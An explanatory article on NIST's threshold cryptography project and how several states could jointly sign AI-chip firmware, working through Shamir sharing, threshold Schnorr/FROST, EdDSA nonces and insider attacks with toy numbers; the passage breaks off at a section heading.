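# NIST's Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography Program and Jointly Signed Firmware for AI Chips

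## How several parties sign with one key, and what a NIST standard is

Threshold cryptography lets several parties use one private key together without any of them ever holding the whole key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes cryptographic standards for the federal government, has studied it since 2018 in a project called Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography. One proposed use is signing firmware for AI chips. Several states would sign each update jointly, and the chips would reject an update from any one state acting alone. Whether states would want a NIST standard before relying on this depends partly on the mathematics and partly on how much NIST's documents matter outside the US government.

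### Signatures and firmware

A digital signature is a string of bits that travels with a message. According to NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures*, it gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the message and that nobody altered it afterwards. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which must stay secret, and anyone can check them with the signer's public key. The signer usually runs the message through a hash function, which condenses text of any length into a short digest, and signs the digest. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) covers three techniques (RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA) and lists software distribution among their uses. In August 2024 the Secretary of Commerce approved two more standards, for signatures meant to withstand an attacker with a quantum computer.

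All of this depends on the private key staying secret, because a thief who copies it can sign anything and the forged signatures will pass verification. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) describe a party with access to the key as a point of failure for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Firmware is software that controls a device's hardware at a low level. According to NIST, it is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Malicious firmware is dangerous because it runs beneath all the machine's other software, so manufacturers sign their firmware and build devices that check the signature. When an update arrives, the device computes the new code's digest and verifies the signature using a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. If the check fails, the device keeps its old firmware.

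Intel's scheme for PCs shows what "fixed in the hardware" can mean. According to the online guide *Intel® Boot Guard*, the hardware stores a read-only hash of one public key. That key verifies a list of further keys, and one of those verifies a record of what the first block of boot code should look like. The first block then checks the next. Only the stored hash has to be permanent. Data-center hardware needs the same kind of protection. The secure-boot guidance from the Open Compute Project, a group that publishes open hardware designs, is meant to authenticate all the changeable firmware in a system's devices.

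A chip built this way will run any firmware signed by the holder of the matching private key. Several states could share that power by each signing with its own key and having the chip count the valid signatures, or by dividing a single key among themselves.

### Dividing a key

The idea of dividing a secret goes back to the cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial. In his scheme, n parties each hold one share of a secret; any k of them can recover it, and k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The number k is the quorum, which is 5 in a "5-of-7" scheme.

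The construction uses the fact that k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, just as two points determine a line and three determine a parabola. Whoever divides the secret picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each party the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point.

If the quorum is two of three parties and the secret key is 7, the polynomial is a line such as f(x) = 7 + 3x, where the slope 3 is random. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The three shares are 10 for f(1), 2 for f(2) (the remainder of 13), and 5 for f(3) (the remainder of 16).

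Suppose parties 1 and 3 want to recover the secret. They multiply their shares by weights called Lagrange coefficients, which depend only on who is taking part, and add the results modulo 11. Party 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), or 3/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1. The weight is therefore 3 × 6 = 18, which reduces to 7. Party 3's weight is 1/(1 − 3), which reduces to 5. The sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which reduces to 7, the key.

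Party 1 cannot work out the secret alone. It knows that the line passes through (1, 10), but there is exactly one such line for each candidate secret from 0 to 10, and all eleven are equally likely. More computing power does not help, because the share on its own contains no information about the secret.

Shamir also pointed out that the shares can change while the secret stays the same. With the new line 7 + 6x, the three shares become 2, 8 and 3. A thief who stole party 1's old share (10) last year and steals party 2's new one (8) today would combine them and get 1 instead of 7. A more important member can also hold several shares. In his example, any three executives can sign a company check, and the president, who holds three shares, can sign alone.

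That example has a weakness if the parties distrust one another. In Shamir's version, three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the check and destroys the key. While the machine holds the whole key, anyone who has tampered with it can keep a copy. Executives in one office might accept that risk, but rival governments would have to agree on whose machine to use. In a threshold signature scheme, the parties sign with their shares and never rebuild the key.

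### A threshold signature worked by hand

Schnorr's signature is the easiest to divide. It needs a set of numbers in which powers are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The toy version uses the powers of 2 modulo 23. Since 2^11 = 2048 leaves remainder 1, the powers repeat after eleven steps, so arithmetic on the exponents is modulo 11. The private key is still 7. The public key is 13, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23.

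A single signer proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a fresh random number r, the nonce, and compute R = 2^r.
2. Hash R, the public key and the message together to get a number c, the challenge.
3. Compute z = r + c × (private key), modulo 11. The signature is the pair (R, z).

The verifier recomputes c and checks that 2^z equals R × (public key)^c, modulo 23. A correctly computed signature passes because both sides are 2 raised to the same exponent.

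Step 3 only multiplies the key by a known number and adds the result to another number. Recombining Shamir's shares also uses multiplication and addition, so each party can do its part of step 3 on its own share, and the parts add up to the full result. Suppose parties 1 and 3 sign a message and the challenge is 6.

| | Party 1 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the key | 10 | 5 |
| Lagrange coefficient | 7 | 5 |
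| Nonce | 4 | 9 |
| Published commitment, 2^nonce mod 23 | 16 | 6 |
| Partial signature, mod 11 | 4 + 7 × 10 × 6 = 424, leaving 6 | 9 + 5 × 5 × 6 = 159, leaving 5 |

The commitments multiply to 16 × 6 = 96, which leaves R = 4. The partial signatures add to 6 + 5 = 11, which leaves z = 0. So the signature is (4, 0).

A single signer who held the whole key 7 and happened to pick the nonce 2 would have produced the same signature, with R = 2^2 = 4 and z = 2 + 6 × 7 = 44, which leaves 0 when divided by 11. The signature also passes the ordinary check. The left side is 2^0 = 1. The right side is 4 × 13^6, and 13^6 leaves 6 when divided by 23, so the right side becomes 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves 1.

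Neither party revealed its share or its nonce, and the verifier cannot tell how many parties signed. NIST calls a scheme with this kind of output interchangeable. A chip that already checks such signatures therefore needs no new circuitry to accept jointly signed firmware.

The toy example leaves out nearly everything that makes such a scheme safe. Its numbers are so small that anyone can recover the key 7 from the public key 13 by trying eleven exponents. The common curve Ed25519 uses a 76-digit number in place of the toy's 11. The challenge was also given rather than computed. The remaining gaps are easiest to see by comparing the example with a full specification, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024). Like the toy example, its first set of test values has parties 1 and 3 signing in a 2-of-3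 scheme.

In FROST, each party prepares two nonces, a "hiding" one and a "binding" one, and publishes a commitment to each. Each party then computes a binding factor by hashing the public key, the message, everyone's commitments and its own number. Its partial signature is the hiding nonce, plus the binding nonce times the binding factor, plus the same product of coefficient, share and challenge as in the table. The binding nonce term ties each partial signature to one message and one set of commitments, which blocks forgery attacks that worked on earlier Schnorr threshold schemes. Each party must delete its nonces after use, because reusing one can reveal the key.

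Connolly and colleagues recommend that parties check what they are signing rather than sign every message they receive. This applies directly to firmware, because a state that approves every file the coordinator sends adds nothing to the security of the scheme, even if the mathematics is sound.

### Secrecy, forgery and availability

A threshold scheme can fail in three ways. Key secrecy fails if an attacker learns the private key. Unforgeability fails if an attacker obtains a valid signature on a message that no honest party agreed to sign. This can happen without the attacker learning the key, as in the attacks that FROST's binding nonces prevent. Availability fails if the honest parties want a signature but cannot produce one.

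NIST's project page, *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, describes an f-out-of-n threshold, in which the key stays secret as long as no more than f of the n parties are corrupted. This corruption threshold is different from the quorum, and it depends on the property being protected. In a 5-of-7 FROST scheme, an attacker who controls four parties and the coordinator who relays the messages still cannot forge a signature, so f is 4 for forgery. Three parties can stop all signing by refusing to take part, because only four remain, so f is at most 2 for availability. Raising the quorum makes forgery harder but lets fewer parties block signing.

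Shamir saw the number of shares issued, n, and the number needed to recover the key, k, as choices for the group. He wrote that giving every member a veto can paralyze the group's activities, and that the right k and n let a large enough majority act while letting a large enough minority block it. He singled out n = 2k − 1 as a robust balance. In a 4-of-7 scheme, for example, the group can still recover the key after losing three shares, but a thief with only three shares cannot recover it.

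FROST's guarantees are also weakest on availability. Every party chosen for a signing run has to follow the protocol, and a single bad partial signature makes the joint signature invalid. The coordinator can identify who sent it, since each share has its own public key. In the toy example, party 1's public key is 2^10, which leaves 12. The coordinator checks party 1's partial signature by comparing 2^6 with 16 × 12^9 (the exponent 9 is the challenge 6 times the coefficient 7, modulo 11), and both leave 18. If a party's check fails, the coordinator can exclude that party from the next run. FROST has no mechanism for identifying a party that stays silent, so the surrounding application has to detect it. Connolly and colleagues point to a wrapper protocol called ROAST for users who need signing to succeed despite misbehavior. For jointly signed firmware, the practical worry is that one stalling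 signer could delay a security fix.

### Who makes the key

In the toy example, somebody chose the key 7, drew the line and handed out the shares. Connolly and colleagues call this person a trusted dealer and say the dealer must be trusted to use good randomness, keep the secret values confidential and delete them after handing out the shares.

The parties can check part of the dealer's work. Along with the shares, the dealer publishes 2 raised to each coefficient of the polynomial, here 2^7, which leaves 13, and 2^3, which leaves 8. Party 3, whose share is 5, computes 2^5, which leaves 9, and compares it with 13 × 8^3, which also leaves 9. The two match, so its share lies on the same line as everyone else's. No calculation can show whether the dealer kept a copy of the key, 7. A dealer who did can sign without the quorum for as long as the key is in use.

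Distributed key generation (DKG) works without a dealer. In the simplest form, each party acts as dealer for its own random secret, and the private key is the sum of those secrets. Say party 1 draws the line 3 + x, party 2 draws 5 + 4x and party 3 draws 10 + 9x. Each sends every other party the value of its line at that party's number. Party 1 has 4 from its own line, 9 from party 2's and 8 from party 3's, which add to 21, or 10 modulo 11. The other two end up with 2 and 5. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 3x modulo 11. The public key is the product of 2^3, 2^5 and 2^10, which is again 13, so the parties can compute it without anyone computing the private key, 7.

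A real DKG protocol must also stop a party from choosing its line after seeing what the others published, and settle what happens when someone hands out a bad share. Connolly and colleagues leave key generation outside the scope of FROST and describe the dealer method in an appendix for reference, but when they claim that nobody can forge a signature, they assume that the parties got their shares securely by either method. For states that do not trust one another, a dealer would be the single key holder they were trying to avoid, so joint signing would in practice need DKG.

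### What NIST issues

NIST publishes on cryptography in several series, which differ a good deal in how binding they are. Its *Publications* catalog describes Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) as security standards; Special Publications (SPs) as guidelines, technical specifications and recommendations; and Interagency or Internal Reports (IRs) as reports of research findings.

A FIPS is NIST's most authoritative type of standard. NIST writes it, the Secretary of Commerce approves it, and NIST reviews it every five years. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, not every FIPS is mandatory; each has a section explaining when it applies. Many private firms adopt FIPS voluntarily, but federal agencies cannot waive a mandatory one. For example, agencies must use the Digital Signature Standard when they design public-key signature systems to protect sensitive unclassified information,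 and so must contractors who run such systems for them. The standard does not cover national security systems, and NIST warns in it that conformance does not ensure that a particular implementation is secure.

Special Publications (SPs) in the 800 series, on computer security, can also specify cryptography in full detail. Whether a federal agency must follow one depends on statutes, regulations and policies made elsewhere, such as those of the White House budget office. NIST explains that "shall" in an SP marks a requirement for implementing the document correctly, not a legal requirement to implement it. Outside the federal government, adoption is voluntary unless a contract or a body that oversees the user requires it.

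None of this binds a foreign government. A state could choose to adopt a FIPS or an SP, or a group of states could write one into an agreement, in which case the agreement would make it binding.

NIST Internal Reports contain background research. They are not standards, and agencies are not obliged to follow them. GovInfo, the US government's publications site, notes that the series may include results "of transitory or limited interest". The threshold project's main publications so far are all Internal Reports, including the Threshold Call of January 2026, in which Brandão and Peralta invite researchers to submit schemes. Its dozens of numbered "shall" requirements apply only to teams that choose to submit. The call's stated aim is to produce reference material for experts to examine, which may inform later NIST recommendations. FROST is not a standard either, as its introduction states.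 The Internet Research Task Force published it as an informational document.

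## 2018 to 2021: the first reports and the criteria

NIST published a draft of its first report on threshold cryptography, *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), in July 2018 and the final version in March 2019, before deciding whether to standardize anything. The report was meant to start a discussion that might lead to standards. It used older techniques as examples and did not assess the newest research, to avoid favoring any scheme.

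### How single devices lose keys

Cryptographers usually analyze an algorithm as if the device running it computes correctly and keeps its internal values secret. Real devices can leak those values. Brandão and colleagues list software bugs such as Heartbleed and processor flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown, which let attackers read memory that holds keys. A thief can also remove a computer's memory and recover keys from it seconds or even minutes later. Side-channel attacks use outside measurements of how long a device takes, how much power it draws or what radiation it gives off. In a fault attack, someone disturbs the device, for instance by changing its supply voltage, and works out the key from the faulty result. Leaks like these can expose the master key that authenticates a device's firmware.

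If the parties divide the key, one such leak reveals only one share. But the attacker can now target several machines and the network between them, rather than a single device.

### Better secrecy, worse availability

The report's main example is an RSA signature that three parties make together. An RSA private key is an exponent. The signer raises the message's digest to that power. The verifier raises the result to a public exponent and should get the digest back. In a toy version, arithmetic is modulo 33 and exponents are modulo 20, with a private exponent of 7 and a public exponent of 3. A dealer splits 7 into the shares 4, 9 and 14, which add up to 27, or 7 modulo 20.

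To sign the digest 2, the parties compute 2^4, 2^9 and 2^14, which have remainders of 16, 17 and 16 when divided by 33. The product of these remainders is 29 modulo 33. A single holder of the key would compute 2^7 and get the same signature, 29. The verifier computes 29^3 modulo 33, gets 2, and accepts the signature because the result matches the digest.

A thief with two of the three shares learns nothing about the private exponent, so the corruption threshold for secrecy is 2. The threshold for availability is 0, because all three parties must take part in signing. A party can also send a wrong value. If party 3 sends 15 instead of 16, the product leaves a remainder of 21, and the verifier rejects it because 21^3 also leaves 21 instead of the expected value. Brandão and colleagues point out that when the application checks signatures this way, a bad share threatens availability rather than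 integrity. A chip that verifies its firmware already makes this check.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the trade-off can be. Suppose that in one year an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing the secret on any given machine and a separate 10% chance of disabling that machine, and that the machines fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker gets the key | Chance that signing stops |
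|---|---|---|
| One device | 10% | 10% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |

When three parties must all sign, the chance that secrecy holds rises from 90% to 99.9%, but the chance of a year without interruption falls from 90% to 72.9%. The 2-of-3 and 5-of-7 schemes do better than the single device on both measures.

That advantage can disappear over time. If stolen shares stay useful and the attacks continue at the same rate, each machine has a 65% chance of losing its share within ten years. There is a 72% chance that at least two of the three lose theirs, so the 2-of-3 scheme is more likely than the single device to lose the key over that period. Brandão and colleagues call this a well-known result in fault tolerance. Their remedy is to regularly restore the machines to an uncompromised state, which includes refreshing the shares as Shamir described.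 If yearly restoration removes any intruder, a thief needs two shares from the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 25%.

The calculation also assumes that breaking into one machine does not make it easier to break into the next. If all the machines run the same operating system, one flaw may expose them all. The report suggests varying the operating systems, vendors, processors and locations, but warns that nobody can reliably predict how much effort an attacker will make. Seven governments that all used the same signing module would share a point of failure, whatever their quorum.

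### Describing a scheme

Because a quorum alone is a weak indicator of a scheme's security, Brandão and colleagues propose describing each scheme by its thresholds, communication interfaces, computing platform, and setup and maintenance.

The thresholds depend on the attacker as well as on the property to be protected. A passive attacker reads the secrets of corrupted parties, who keep following the protocol. An active attacker can also make them deviate from it in any way. A static attacker picks targets in advance, while an adaptive one chooses them as the protocol runs, such as a party that has just become the leader.

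Suppose seven parties receive several signing requests at once and have to agree on an order. With suitable timing assumptions, they can tolerate three corrupted parties if those parties can only crash. If corrupted parties can lie, the limit drops to two in the standard setting. If the parties can sign their messages to one another, using public keys that everyone already trusts, agreement is possible in principle with a single honest party.

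Communication matters because a client (whoever requests the operation) may contact every party or only one. If it contacts only one and that party fails, signing can stop even though the key is safe. Setup covers who admits members, who replaces a compromised machine, and whether there is a dealer. The report also notes that the parties may have no interest in the result, like servers that provide a service to outside clients. States signing chip firmware would have a strong interest in the result and would need membership rules that all of them accept.

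### Testing a system with no single box

When the report appeared, US and Canadian federal agencies had to use validated cryptographic products, which independent laboratories tested against the security requirements in a standard called FIPS 140-2. That standard already had a rule for divided keys: if a user needs n components to rebuild a key, n − 1 of them must reveal nothing about it except its length. Shamir's scheme can meet this rule. Brandão and colleagues considered the rule insufficient because a product could comply and still rebuild the whole key every time it signed.

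A laboratory can inspect the physical boundary of a hardware module, but seven computers in seven countries have no common casing, and the laboratory may be unable to reproduce the network between them. It would also have to test any clock, random number generator or combiner that the parties rely on. The authors still preferred a fixed list of requirements to the Common Criteria, a certification scheme in which each product can have its own security claims, because Common Criteria evaluations take longer and require more expertise.

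The follow-up report, *NIST Roadmap Toward Criteria for Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and Vassilev, 2020), describes how NIST tests algorithms. NIST's server and the developer's implementation run the same test case, and one side checks that the results match. For a threshold signature, a match would show that the result is correct, but not that the parties had kept the key divided, since one machine holding the whole key could produce the same result. States that distrust one another would care most about whether the key had stayed divided.

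### The 2019 workshop and the two tracks

NIST held a workshop for people from industry, academia and government at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, on 11 and 12 March 2019. The talks covered validation, threshold versions of ECDSA and Schnorr signatures, and post-quantum schemes, which aim to withstand quantum computers. According to Brandão and colleagues, the feedback confirmed there was enough interest and knowledge to begin standardizing. People who attend a workshop on threshold cryptography probably already favor it, so their feedback is better evidence that researchers were ready for a standard than that users were asking for one.

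The workshop also supported dividing the work into two tracks. In the single-device track, the "parties" are components inside one chip. A designer splits secret values into shares so that no single wire carries a real secret bit, and under some models the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares. The main candidate for this track was AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. The multi-party track deals with separate machines, possibly far apart. Operators can patch or replace these machines one at a time, but the machines may have to reach agreement over an unreliable network.

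The tracks can be combined, since each party in a multi-party scheme can use a chip with this internal protection. NIST has since moved the single-device work to a separate project. Joint firmware signing by states belongs to the multi-party track.

### From "standards" to "criteria"

The roadmap's title changed between the draft and the final version. *Towards NIST Standards for Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and Vassilev, 2019), the November 2019 draft, proposed a preliminary roadmap toward standardization. In the final version of July 2020, Brandão and colleagues described the document as preparation for devising criteria. NIST records the new title on its project page but gives no reason for the change.

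The aim does not seem to have changed, since the final text still describes the project as an effort to standardize threshold schemes. It says, though, that "standards" need not mean a FIPS. NIST might instead add a threshold mode to an existing standard, write guidelines or publish reference definitions of common building blocks. The plan was to develop criteria first, then call for contributions, evaluate them and publish the results. The Threshold Call of 2026 belongs to the second phase.

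They expected the first standards to cover operations that are easy to divide, such as RSA signing, where the shares of the exponent add up to the exponent itself. RSA signing split this way could run on existing hardware security modules, which are hardened devices for storing and using keys. A dealer gives each module a share, the module performs an ordinary RSA operation with it, and an outside computer combines the results.

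That route is less attractive for states, because it needs a dealer. The roadmap lists generating an RSA key without a dealer among the harder problems, because the parties must compute the product of two large primes without any of them learning the primes. It lists generating keys for elliptic-curve signatures such as EdDSA among the easier ones, because simple distributed key generation works for them.

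ECDSA signing is also on the harder list. It requires the inverse of a secret number that the parties hold only in shares, and the inverses of the shares generally don't add up to the inverse of the number. For example, modulo 11, the shares 3 and 4 add up to 7, whose inverse is 8, but the inverses of the shares are 4 and 3, which add up to 7. The parties therefore need a more elaborate protocol.

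Brandão and colleagues excluded two kinds of scheme that matter for firmware. They left out post-quantum schemes because NIST was still evaluating the non-threshold versions. They also left out separate signatures, where each party signs with its own key, because they considered this trivial. That simplicity could be an advantage to a group of states, so the omission is not evidence that a threshold scheme would serve them better. Multi-signatures, which compress the signatures of independent key holders into one short signature, stayed in scope.

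The roadmap's seven use cases do not include governments. The closest is a bank that requires two of its three managers to approve a large transfer.

### Which values the parties can see

In all of these schemes the parties hold the key in shares. The input and output can be in shares too, and Brandão and colleagues distinguish four interfaces:

| Interface | What the client sends | What the client receives | Example of use |
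|---|---|---|---|
| Not-shared-IO | The whole input | The whole output | Ordinary signing |
| Shared-I | Shares of the input | The whole output | Encrypting a text that no party should read |
| Shared-O | The whole input | Shares of the output | Decrypting a message for the client alone |
| Shared-IO | Shares of the input | Shares of the output | Keeping both input and output from the parties |

A proxy can do the splitting and recombining, so the client need not know several parties are involved. The client then has to trust the proxy with any values the proxy has access to.

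Firmware signing fits the first interface because each state needs to inspect the code before approving it, which it could not do with only a meaningless share of it. Hiding the signature would also achieve little, because every chip has to read it. In key generation, by contrast, the client supplies a key length and some general parameters and gets back a public key, while the parties keep their shares of the private key.

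### What interchangeability promises

Brandão and colleagues distinguish interchangeability from a stricter property, functional equivalence. A threshold scheme is functionally equivalent to the ordinary one if, for every input, it produces the same outputs with the same probabilities. Interchangeability requires only that a particular next operation, such as verification, can use the output.

AES always gives the same output for a given key and input, so a correct threshold version is equivalent to the original. A threshold signature scheme can be interchangeable with the standard one without being equivalent to it. Standard EdDSA derives its nonce from secret key material and the message, so signing the same message twice gives the same signature. A threshold version that picks random nonces gives a different signature each time, but the standard verifier accepts them all. This would not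 affect a chip that only verifies firmware, but it would affect an application that needs to recreate an earlier signature.

Interchangeability describes what happens when everyone follows the protocol, and it does not guarantee security. The report gives the example of a joint RSA key generator that produces only primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Its keys work normally, and the restriction may be harmless. If the generator drew its primes from a small set, the keys would still work, but an attacker could find the primes by trying the candidates. Anyone assessing an interchangeable scheme still has to examine how the parties make the output.

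The roadmap also includes auditability, which means that the client can prove to an outsider that several parties took part. A plain threshold signature doesn't prove this, but each party could also sign the output with its own key, or the group could use a multi-signature scheme that identifies its members. States could use such records to settle a dispute about who approved an update. The records could be sent separately from the firmware, so the chip would still check one ordinary signature.

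### The 2020 workshop and Call 2021a

NIST held its second workshop online from 4 to 6 November 2020, this time only on multi-party schemes. The 17 invited talks and 11 shorter briefs were meant to help NIST develop criteria. NIST's index lists four presentations on threshold ECDSA, three on Schnorr or EdDSA signatures and two on generating RSA keys. It also lists two on post-quantum schemes, even though the roadmap had excluded these from the standards effort a few months earlier.

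In 2021 NIST followed this with a request for comments on the criteria, known as Call 2021a. It named six subjects:

- the scope of proposals;
- security idealization, or how to define the perfectly secure system that a protocol should imitate;
- security against different types of adversary;
- the system model, which includes assumptions about the network and the parties;
- threshold profiles, or which numbers of parties and thresholds to consider;
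- building blocks, such as secret sharing, that several schemes could use.

NIST describes the community feedback on multi-party schemes as useful, but its project page does not summarize the responses by subject. The question of adaptive corruption, at least, seems to have remained open. According to *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, a post on the project's public forum, NIST asked in 2021 for approaches that were both practical and secure against adaptive attackers, and repeated the request in both later drafts of the Threshold Call.

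An extreme example shows why this case is difficult. Suppose 100 parties choose five members at random and split a key among them, and all five must sign. An attacker who corrupts 20 parties beforehand has about a 1 in 4,900 chance of controlling all five, while one who can wait until the choice is public needs to corrupt only those five. A proof that covers only the first attacker would not reveal this weakness.

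## 2022 to 2025: the notes on EdDSA and two drafts of the call

NIST's next report, *Notes on Threshold EdDSA/Schnorr Signatures* (Brandão and Davidson, 2022), examined how several parties could jointly produce signatures that an ordinary EdDSA verifier accepts. It recommended a public call for such schemes. NIST drafted a much wider call in 2023 and again in 2025, and finalized it in January 2026.

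### How EdDSA makes its nonce

EdDSA is a variant of Schnorr's signature. It differs from the toy scheme mainly in how the signer gets the nonce, the secret number r that hides the key in z = r + c × (private key). A Schnorr signer picks r at random, which is safe only if the random numbers are good. If a signer uses one nonce for two messages, the signatures give two linear equations in two unknowns, the nonce and the key, and anyone can solve them. Hackers recovered the PlayStation 3's ECDSA signing key this way in 2010, because Sony had reused a nonce across different pieces of software. An attacker with enough signatures can recover a key even if the nonces are only slightly biased.

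EdDSA therefore needs no random numbers at signing time. The signer hashes the private key once and splits the result in two. One half is the signing key, which corresponds to the 7 in the toy scheme. The other half is a nonce-derivation key, which the signer hashes with each message to get that message's nonce. The nonce is deterministic, meaning that it depends only on the key and the message.

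Deterministic nonces, however, can expose the key to an attacker with physical access. The attacker makes the device sign one message twice and disturbs it during one run, so that it computes a wrong challenge. The nonce is the same in both runs but the challenges differ, so the key follows from the same two equations. Brandão and Davidson describe a hybrid that guards against both problems. The signer hashes fresh random bytes together with the nonce-derivation key and the message, so if the random number generator fails, the nonce is still an ordinary deterministic one.

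A verifier cannot tell how the signer generated the nonce, because checking would require the secret nonce-derivation key. Signing with random or hybrid nonces is therefore interchangeable with standard EdDSA, but neither method was approved. The draft of the Digital Signature Standard that Brandão and Davidson worked from specified only deterministic EdDSA signing. A chip could therefore follow the standard exactly when checking a jointly made signature, even if the states that made it had used a method outside the standard.

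### Why the parties cannot each derive a nonce

Brandão and Davidson show that one shortcut to deterministic group signatures lets a single dishonest party steal the others' shares. Each party hashes the message with its own nonce-derivation key and contributes the result, and the contributions add up to a joint nonce. If everyone is honest, the same message always gets the same signature. The attack is possible because no party can check how another made its contribution.

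In the toy 2-of-3 scheme, party 1 is honest and party 3 is corrupt. Party 1 has the share 10 and the Lagrange coefficient 7, and it derives the nonce 4 for a certain firmware update. In the first run, party 3 contributes the commitment 6, as before. The joint commitment is R = 4 and the challenge is 6, so party 1 answers 4 + 7 × 10 × 6 = 424, which is 6 modulo 11.

Party 3 then claims that the run failed and asks to sign the same update again. This time it contributes the commitment 4, so R becomes 16 × 4 = 64, which leaves 18. The challenge is a hash that includes R, so it changes too, say to 2. Party 1 sees the same message, so it derives the same nonce and answers 4 + 7 × 10 × 2 = 144, which leaves 1.

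Party 3 can now work backwards, modulo 11:

1. Subtract one answer from the other: 6 − 1 = 5. The nonce cancels out.
2. Divide by the difference between the challenges, 6 − 2 = 4. Dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 3, so the result is 15, which leaves 4. This is party 1's share times its coefficient.
3. Divide by the coefficient, 7, which is the same as multiplying by 8. The result is 32, which leaves 10, party 1's share.

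Party 3 holds its own share, 5, so it computes 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves 7, the private key. One corrupt party has therefore learned the key, which the scheme was meant to prevent.

A larger quorum would not help. In a 5-of-7 scheme built this way, a corrupt party that saw the partial signatures from two such runs could compute the shares of all four honest signers. With its own share, it would have five, enough to reconstruct the key. The other governments would have seen only a request to sign the same file again.

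A single signer does not have this problem when its device works correctly. Signing the same message twice produces the same nonce, R and challenge, so the second signature is identical to the first and reveals nothing new. The danger arises when someone else can influence R while the signer's own nonce stays fixed.

### Safe ways to make a joint nonce

The parties could follow the standard exactly by holding the nonce-derivation key in shares and computing the hash together. This takes a lot of computation because a hash function such as SHA-512, unlike the rest of the signature, does not break down into steps that each party can do on its own share. The parties have to evaluate it as a circuit of logic gates without revealing the bits that pass through it. One technique is a garbled circuit, an encrypted version of the circuit that one party prepares and another evaluates. The parties then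 have to convert the resulting bits into shares of a number. Brandão and Davidson cite an implementation by Bonte, Smart and Tanguy, which works when a majority of the parties are honest.

A hash function designed for joint computation reduces the work. Alternatively, each party can derive its own nonce, as in the failed shortcut, but attach a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rule, which doesn't reveal its secret. Party 3 could then not have changed its contribution in the second run. One such scheme, MuSig-DN, needs only two rounds of messages and little bandwidth, but its proofs take a lot of computation. Another, by Garillot and colleagues, takes less computation but needs three rounds and more bandwidth.

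If the parties don't need deterministic signatures, they can each pick a random nonce and add the nonces together, as in the original toy example.

| How the parties make the nonce | Same signature each time for one message? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the standard hash jointly | Yes, whichever parties sign | Heavy joint computation |
| Compute a friendlier hash jointly | Yes, but not the signature standard EdDSA would give | Less joint computation |
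| Derive nonces separately, with proofs | Only if the same parties sign | Proofs at every signing |
| Pick random nonces | No | Little beyond ordinary signing |

An EdDSA verifier accepts the output of all four, so random nonces are enough for firmware.

Random nonces are also safer when several parties contribute to them. If party 3's generator is broken and always gives 9, the sum is still random as long as party 1's number is, because adding 9 only shifts it. One honest party with good randomness is enough to hide the joint nonce from outsiders.

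However, the party with the broken generator is still exposed to the other signers. If a government restores its signing computer from a backup and the computer repeats an old nonce, a corrupt co-signer can run the calculation above. Brandão and Davidson want protocols to protect well-behaved parties in this position, and suggest that each party pass its random numbers through a function keyed with a local secret.

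### Attacks from inside the group

Randomly chosen nonces do not stop every attack by a corrupt signer. FROST's binding nonces prevent an attack in which the attacker takes part in many signing runs at the same time. Suppose party 1 has answered two runs with challenges 3 and 5. Its answers are its first nonce plus 3 times a secret product (its share times its Lagrange coefficient), and its second nonce plus 5 times the same product. The two answers add up to a correct answer to the challenge 8, with the sum of the two nonces as the nonce. If the attacker has found a malicious message whose challenge is 8, it now has party 1's partial signature on a message party 1 never saw.

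Finding such a message is difficult with two open runs and much easier with many. The attacker waits to choose its own commitments until it has seen everyone else's in all the open runs. It then tries different values until some of the resulting challenges add up to the one it needs. A known algorithm makes this search far faster than guessing. States that signed updates for several chip models in parallel would give an attacker the open runs it needs.

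One defense is an extra round of messages in which every party locks in its nonce commitment before anyone reveals theirs. According to Brandão and Davidson, recent protocols mostly need two or three rounds, depending on the security they aim to prove. The extra round also closes a hidden channel. Without it, a signer who chooses last can pick a contribution that hides a message in R. Since R is part of the published signature, a compromised machine could use it to leak secrets to anyone who downloads the firmware.

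Key generation has a similar weakness, which Brandão and Davidson illustrate with Alice and Bob, who want a joint key that neither can use alone. In toy numbers, Alice's secret is 3 and her public key is 8. Bob's secret is 5 and his public key is 9, but he waits for Alice to announce her key and then announces 9 divided by 8, which is 4 modulo 23. The joint public key is 8 × 4 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. This is Bob's own public key, so he can sign for both of them. The usual remedy is to make each party prove that it knows the secret behind the key it announces. With numbers of realistic size, Bob could not prove this, because the secret behind his announced key depends on Alice's.

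Changes of membership pose a problem that matters particularly to governments, because when the parties refresh their shares, the public key stays the same and the old shares still work with one another. Brandão and Davidson warn that the parties must delete their old shares, and that all or a large enough majority of the honest parties must agree on some changes, so that no group large enough to sign is still using the old shares. In a 5-of-7 scheme, five states that fell out with the other two and kept their old shares could continue signing updates that every chip accepts.

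### What the notes recommend

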